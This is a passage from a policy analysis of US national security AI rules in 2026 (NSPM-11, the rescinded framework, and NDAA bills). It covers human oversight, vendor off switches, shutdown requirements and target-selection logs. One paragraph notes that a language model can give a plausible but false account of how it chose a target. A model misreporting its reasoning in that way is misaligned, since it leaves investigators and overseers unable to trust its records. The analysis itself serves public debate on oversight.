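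The official's principle is sound, and it gives commanders a reason to insist on careful review. But it assigns responsibility for a mistake without requiring anyone to look for one beforehand. It also depends on superiors finding out about the mistake and wanting to act on it. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

### No off switch for vendors

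Under the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this through contract clauses "or other means". Because the requirement covers a vendor's *capability* to do these things, a promise not to use an off switch would not be enough. An agency may have to run the model on servers the vendor can't access.

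The rule that the government must approve substantial changes helps human oversight by giving the government time to test a new version of a model and warn the analysts who use it. Otherwise, a vendor could replace a translation model without notice after analysts had spent months learning where it makes mistakes. Their training, and any tests the agency ran, would then apply to a model no longer in use.

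However, the rule stops the vendor from acting quickly in an emergency. If its engineers discover that the model misreads a common phrase as a threat, they can't fix or suspend it themselves. They have to tell the agency and wait. The rule also leaves unclear how much of a model's training it covers. A model that refuses certain requests could be said to "prevent use", even though nobody at the company is interfering with it.

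Section 3(b) adds a penalty by requiring the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and certain other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This applies to subcontractors too. Most commentators read the provision as a response to Anthropic, but its wording is broader. On its face, it would also cover a vendor that repeatedly helped an agency conduct unlawful surveillance.

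Agency heads may make exceptions of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. They must personally report each exception in writing to the National Security Adviser and the President's science adviser within 30 days. Breaking Defense suggests that Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency (NSA) uses, is an obvious candidate for an exception.

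The exception procedure in NSPM-11 resembles the framework's waivers, which had a one-year limit and had to be reported to the National Security Adviser. The waivers excused an AI system from a safeguard, but an NSPM-11 exception lets an agency keep buying from a company that the policy would otherwise exclude. Under NSPM-11, an agency head must therefore explain to the White House a decision to keep a disfavored vendor, but not a decision to leave human review out of a watchlisting program.

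The memorandum's effect depends heavily on how contracting officers apply it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the four pillars will become contract requirements. If they do, contracts could define "controllable" more precisely than section 6 does, for example by requiring contractors to supply logs and a way for operators to reject a recommendation.

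### The policy that could bring human oversight back

Section 3(c) is the most likely way for the framework's safeguards to return. It ordered "an appropriate policy" for governing AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements, by September 3, 2026. The policy "should maximize consistency" with the government's rules for other AI, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

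Russell Vought, the budget director, had signed M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* notes that the memo exempts national security systems, as M-24-10 had. Its high-impact category is similar to the framework's. According to FairNow, an AI compliance company, the memo's category covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that can materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to critical government services. OMB also listed uses it presumes to be high-impact.

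Agencies must follow minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, independent review and human oversight, according to OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Human oversight must include intervention and accountability, and where practicable, the AI must have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Friedler and Selbst found that M-25-21 also kept appeals and the rule that agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Agencies must also have a Chief AI Officer and publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

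If the new policy applied these rules to software that labels people as terrorist threats, the use would be high-impact because a label can deprive someone of their liberty. The agency would have to test the software, provide human oversight and stop using it if it could not comply. That would be stricter than the framework, which did not expressly require agencies to switch off a system that had gone wrong.

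Other safeguards would be unlikely to return this way:

- M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. The warning on AI-only intelligence reports, the conditions for casualty estimates and the nuclear clause would all need separate rules.
- Its definition centers on effects on people's rights and safety. The framework also counted risks to international norms and to national security in general, so a model that helps choose which foreign computer networks to attack might no longer qualify.
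- Its public inventories and its appeals are hard to combine with secrecy. The drafters could easily decide that consistency on these points was not "appropriate".

Even a faithful copy of M-25-21 would leave agencies considerable discretion. The Federation of American Scientists describes M-25-21 as similar to the Biden rules in its elements but more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses the similarity. Both descriptions are fair, but the flexibility matters more in a secret program, where journalists and courts are unlikely to notice if an agency interprets "high-impact" narrowly.

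Trump assigned the drafting jointly to the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems. A week after NSPM-11, he gave the committee a new charter. ExecutiveGov reports that under the charter, the committee sets baseline cybersecurity requirements, issues directives and standards for all national security systems, and oversees how agencies carry them out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets the committee direct an agency head to take any lawful action to protect a system from a known or reasonably suspected information security threat.

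That power would be strong if it covered oversight failures, but it concerns security. A system can be safe from hackers and still put the wrong people on a watchlist. The committee's expertise will help more with questions such as who can alter a model than with how long an analyst should spend on each flag. The budget office, which wrote the civilian rules on human oversight, would have to handle questions like the second. Section 3(c) also requires consultation with the heads of relevant intelligence agencies, but not with privacy or civil liberties officers.

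### Which documents had appeared by December 2026

NSPM-11 set two main deadlines, September 3 and October 3, 2026. None of the documents that bear most directly on oversight had turned up in public by December 6:

| Document | Deadline | Had to be public? | Result on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | September 3 | Not expressly | No new version found |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | September 3 | Not expressly | Not found |
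| Classified annex | September 3 | No | No report of it found |
| Joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance | October 3 | After White House review | No report of it found |
| Standard testing methods | October 3 | After review, "where appropriate" | No report of them found |
| AI training curriculum | October 3 | Not expressly | No report of it found |

The result for the governance policy rests on one web search and one news search. Only one general news search covered the annex and the October documents, so not finding them is weaker evidence that they were not produced. The annex could exist without any outsider knowing. Agencies could also have submitted the strategy and the testing methods on time, with White House officials still reviewing them two months later.

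The missing governance policy matters most, though the committee may have sent it to agencies without publishing it. If it does not exist, no government-wide rule has required agencies for six months to have a person review AI recommendations in national security systems, apart from autonomous weapons and whatever the annex contains. The delay may also have held up changes inside the agencies, because section 3(e) directs them to update their policies after the new guidance is out. That could have kept older safeguards, such as ODNI's directive, in place longer.

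Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the memorandum, notes that outsiders can't easily assess changes to human oversight and command responsibility when the operational details are classified. It predicts that other major countries will watch the United States and adjust their own policies. Countries that can't see American limits on military AI, though, have little reason to adopt similar ones.

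### The White House's case against the old rules

The White House argued in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption, created dangerous dependence on single vendors and made it harder for troops to get the best technology. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, added that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

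The complaint about bureaucracy has some basis. Agencies had to finish the framework's assessments and tests before a high-impact use could start, and a small team with a useful tool might have given up. The obvious remedy would have been to shorten the forms or exempt low-risk versions of a use. Trump could have had the National Security Council's deputies amend the framework to do this.

The fact sheet gives no example of a system that the framework delayed. It does mention that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The framework was still in force then. The agreements do not prove that its rules caused no difficulty, since signing a contract is easier than fielding a tool, but they weaken the claim that the framework kept advanced AI from the troops. They also show that agencies could reduce their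 dependence on single vendors under the framework, which contained nothing that favored one supplier over another.

The White House did not identify the "ideological mandates". The most likely candidates are the provisions on bias and the framework's requirement that Chief AI Officers promote "equity and inclusion" in how agencies governed AI. If so, the objection concerned a small part of the text and does not explain why the rules on casualty estimates, AI-only intelligence reports and nuclear weapons also had to be removed.

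### Continuity, caution or removed guardrails

Commentators disagreed widely about how much had changed. Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Nguyen and Horowitz assessed it separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Michael Horowitz based his case for continuity mainly on the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, which experts from both parties had wanted for years. He worried about whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy, because a system built on human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

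Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, was more positive about the design. He described a government that depends on AI it did not build and is trying to find ways to trust it, through testing, contract terms and several competing suppliers. In his reading, a system must be secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong". He also noted that the Biden administration had relied on a civilian standards body for voluntary testing of frontier models, while NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies.

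This reading credits the memorandum with more than its text supports. NSPM-11 requires "corrective action as needed", which need not mean switching a system off. Nguyen also lists independent evaluation among the new safeguards, but the memorandum never mentions it, while the framework required it where practicable. Nguyen's account of what the memorandum leaves open is better supported. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance but does not settle whether the vendor, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is unlawful.

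Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, also told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break". He approved of the emphasis on testing and controllability but warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

EPIC, the privacy group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, accusing the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law also protects many noncitizens, including permanent residents. The wording can't take away anyone's constitutional rights, and the memorandum elsewhere requires agencies to follow the law, but an analyst following it could still conclude that a permanent resident's data needs less care. The framework's bans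 had mostly protected any "individual" or "person", including foreigners abroad.

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, read the memorandum as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance". He cited its testing requirement, its ban on unlawful surveillance and its concern about contractors with their own agendas, and contrasted these with the hands-off approach of Trump's 2025 orders. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead described the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

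These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the writers compare NSPM-11 with different things. Klare compares it with what Trump had said about AI in 2025, and next to those statements a demand for rigorous testing does look cautious. EPIC and *Small Wars Journal* compare it with NSM-25, which is the better comparison for judging human oversight because the framework had formally bound agencies until the day Trump signed NSPM-11. An agency that needed a written waiver on June 4 to skip human oversight of a high-impact system no longer needed one on June 6, as far as the public text shows.

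Horowitz is right that the two presidents' stated principles overlap, since both wanted lawful, tested AI with people accountable for it. The framework's particular contribution was to turn those principles into requirements that someone could check, such as a filed assessment, a named reviewer or a waiver with an expiry date. Whether requirements like these continue depends on the governance policy that was due in September.

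## Bills to write human oversight into law

The governance policy due in September depends on the same executive branch that removed the framework. Congress can impose oversight rules itself, and in 2026 both chambers drafted such rules for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, the annual defense policy law. No version had become law by early December.

Trump ended NSM-25 with a signature, but repealing a statute requires both chambers of Congress to pass a bill. Congress can also require officials to report on their compliance and withhold money until they do. On another subject, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's draft of the NDAA, limits the Air Force secretary's travel funds until a briefing on a laboratory project takes place. The committee's summary of its AI rules mentions no such penalty.

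The NDAA suits this purpose because Congress passes it every year, while a separate bill on military AI might never get a vote. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress has used the NDAA to limit the executive before. The fiscal 2019 law effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the fiscal 2026 law banned certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's.

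### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate committee finished its draft on June 10, 2026, five days after Trump rescinded the framework. The draft's AI rules largely follow a bill that Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules, according to Arms Control Today. The draft also borrows from a bill by Democratic Senator Mark Kelly and Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

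The draft would turn Directive 3000.09's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. It would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Neither phrase is precise, but the draft adds requirements that someone could check. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators enough data to do it;
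- include a way to intervene or shut the system down;
- have fail-safes that enable manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- comply with the law of war, rules of engagement, treaties and Pentagon policy.

Under this rule, a person must supervise the system and be able to stop it, but need not approve each attack. The rule could still be stricter than the directive, which permits some weapons that an operator can't stop after activating them, such as a drone that hunts for enemy radars. If the shutdown rule applied to every autonomous weapon, that drone would need a way to end its mission. Because an enemy can jam its radio link, engineers might program it to break off whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat it just by jamming the link.

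The record-keeping rule would be most useful after a mistake. For the strike on the school in Minab, a good record would show investigators whether the military's Maven software had recommended the site and how old the underlying information was. Recording the "logic" is harder. A language model can give a plausible but false account of how it made a choice, so a log of the inputs and outputs would be more reliable evidence.

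The draft would also write the directive's senior reviews into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes them as covering autonomous weapons "and AI capabilities". If "AI capabilities" includes software that recommends targets, the reviews required by law would cover Maven, which the directive does not. A review before fielding could establish how long an officer needs to check each target properly, though it would not give the officer more time to do so.

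Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether they would survive. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive reviews of a weapon when only Pentagon policy requires them. If Congress required the reviews, waiving them would normally need permission in the law. Congress should settle this explicitly so that the Pentagon's lawyers don't have to do so during an emergency.

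The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programs that develop weapons, would be responsible for testing. The office would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. This requirement is firmer than the framework's, which told agencies to arrange independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable". However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have to test more systems with a much smaller staff.

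The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. For example, an officer might cancel a strike after noticing a playground that the software had missed. Because nobody was hurt, the unit might not otherwise report the mistake to others, and another unit using the same software could repeat it.

The bill also promotes military AI. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. A separate provision, from Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Such erosion matters for human oversight because an analyst who no longer practices identifying missile launchers is unlikely to notice when the software misidentifies one.

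### Nuclear targeting and domestic surveillance

The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The draft's ban would be stronger than both the fiscal 2025 provision, which only states a policy, and the framework's clause, which applied only when an agency meant to remove the human.

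The Senate draft is also narrower than that clause, which covered the steps that inform and execute a president's decision. Under the draft, AI could still assess a warning of attack and rank the President's options. Arguably, it could even carry out a launch order, because the President would still have made the decision.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a broader limit in a June 2 bill. It would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, which the committee's draft would not. The ban could also cover more than the framework, whose clause probably did not apply to the targets that planners choose years before a crisis. Those choices largely determine a president's options when only minutes are left. But nuclear planners have long used computers, so a ban would need a workable distinction between AI and ordinary calculation.

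Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, also Democrats, introduced their own bills in the same weeks. Arms Control Today reports that the committee's draft has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the Democratic senators' other proposals. A law limiting surveillance, one of the two issues in the Anthropic dispute, would apply to every vendor's models, even under a contract that allows "any lawful use".

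### The House's lighter version

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill late on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Trump signed NSPM-11 the next day. The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, within a year of enactment, while NSPM-11 allowed only 90 days.

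The House text covers many of the same issues as the Senate's but leaves the Pentagon to decide most of them. Its strongest requirement is that the updated policy preserve "existing human command responsibility" for the use of force. The policy would need procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack.

Naming those people in advance would make it harder for anyone involved to blame someone else or the software. But an officer can be clearly responsible for a strike and still have only ten seconds and an outdated file to judge it by. The word "existing" also suggests that the House mainly wanted to prevent a loss of accountability. Because the details would be in a Pentagon policy, a later defense secretary could change many of them without returning to Congress.

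The two chambers agreed more closely on learning from failures. The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a section on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, though the word "vulnerabilities" suggests that the committee was more concerned with hacking than with bad targeting advice.

### How much of the framework would return

| Subject | The 2024 framework | The Senate committee's draft |
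|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Defense, intelligence and other national security agencies | The Department of Defense |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | The directive's standard and reviews become law, with added requirements |
| Testing | Required for high-impact uses, but waivable | Required, with a role for the Pentagon's operational test office |
| Failures and near misses | Reporting channels inside each agency | A central repository |
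| Nuclear weapons | No deliberate removal of the human who helps inform or execute the decision | No AI decision to launch or detonate |
| Watchlists | Presumed high-impact | Not covered |
| Immigration decisions | A person had to make the final one | Not covered |
| Intelligence reports based solely on AI | Required a warning | Not covered |

The Senate draft is strongest on weapons, where the framework added least because it deferred to the directive. For most other uses, the draft would restore little of the framework's oversight. For example, the framework's minimum practices applied when an AI system labeled a traveler a terrorist threat. If the label were wrong, the Senate draft would help the traveler only if the military then considered using force against them, not if a border officer turned them away.

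The gap exists partly because Congress divides its work among committees. The armed services committees write laws for the Pentagon, while other committees oversee immigration and most intelligence work. A warning on AI-written reports would fit naturally in the annual intelligence authorization act, and a rule on asylum decisions could go into immigration law. Congress would probably need several laws to replace the single White House document.

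Omitting the framework's conditions for estimating civilian casualties is less excusable, because this is military work. Arms Control Today's account of the draft mentions no specific rule on such estimates. The draft's general requirements for testing and human judgment might cover the Pentagon's software, but unlike the framework, they would not bind the CIA.

### Durable rules and changing technology

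The best argument for a statute is that the framework's minimum practices lasted less than fourteen months. An agency has little reason to spend years building a good testing program if the next president may cancel the requirement. A statute would also make elected representatives debate the limits in public, which answers the complaint that unelected company executives were setting them. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust limits in the NDAA. The center is a liberal think tank, but the Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed text, which shows that the idea has support in both parties.

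The main argument against these bills is that Congress may write the wrong rule into law. AI changes several times a year, and a detailed standard could be out of date before the Pentagon finishes implementing it. A military that can't adapt its weapons quickly may also lose people to an enemy that can.

This objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A required accuracy score for image recognition could soon be too low or measure the wrong thing, while a duty to record why software selected a target should still make sense in ten years. Most of the Senate's requirements are closer to the recording duty. The shutdown requirement is riskier because jamming may make it hard for some weapons to meet. Congress could allow a narrow exception that the Pentagon must report.

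Basumallik and colleagues suggest preserving some power to waive the rules, or adding a sunset clause that ends them after one or two years unless Congress renews them. A sunset clause would force lawmakers to revisit the rules, but it would give up much of the advantage of a statute. If Congress passed the rules in December 2026 with a two-year limit, they would expire about a month before the next president takes office. Opponents would then only have to block a renewal, which is far easier than passing a repeal. Congress could instead require a review every two years while leaving the rules in force.

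Writing a requirement into law does not guarantee that it works, either. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, including their testing and their compliance with ethical principles. Congress gave it until June 2027 to write the standard and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool that 300 officers use might not have to be assessed. Basumallik and colleagues worry that such exclusions may apply to some of the riskiest systems.

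Officials can also ignore a statute, as Trump did when he dismissed inspectors general without the required notice to Congress. A president might argue that a limit on weapons interferes with the powers of the commander in chief. Courts often avoid such disputes, so enforcement would depend largely on Congress's willingness to keep questioning officials and to withhold funding. Still, a defense secretary who skipped a review required by statute would be breaking the law, not just departing from a policy that the president could change at any time.

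### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft on October 15, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own.

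A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8. It is almost certainly a compromise between the chambers, since it provides for a joint explanatory statement and combines a Senate section on assessing quantum computing programs with a House pilot program on biological manufacturing. It also includes an intelligence authorization act. Searches found no record of a Senate floor vote, final passage or a presidential signature.

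It is still unconfirmed which of the human oversight provisions survived the negotiations. Incident reporting had good prospects because both chambers had proposed a version of it. Some instruction to update the Pentagon's policy also had good prospects. The requirements for shutdown controls and target records were more likely to be dropped, since the House had preferred to leave such details to the Pentagon. Their supporters had some leverage, though, because a defense bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans did not have that many alone.
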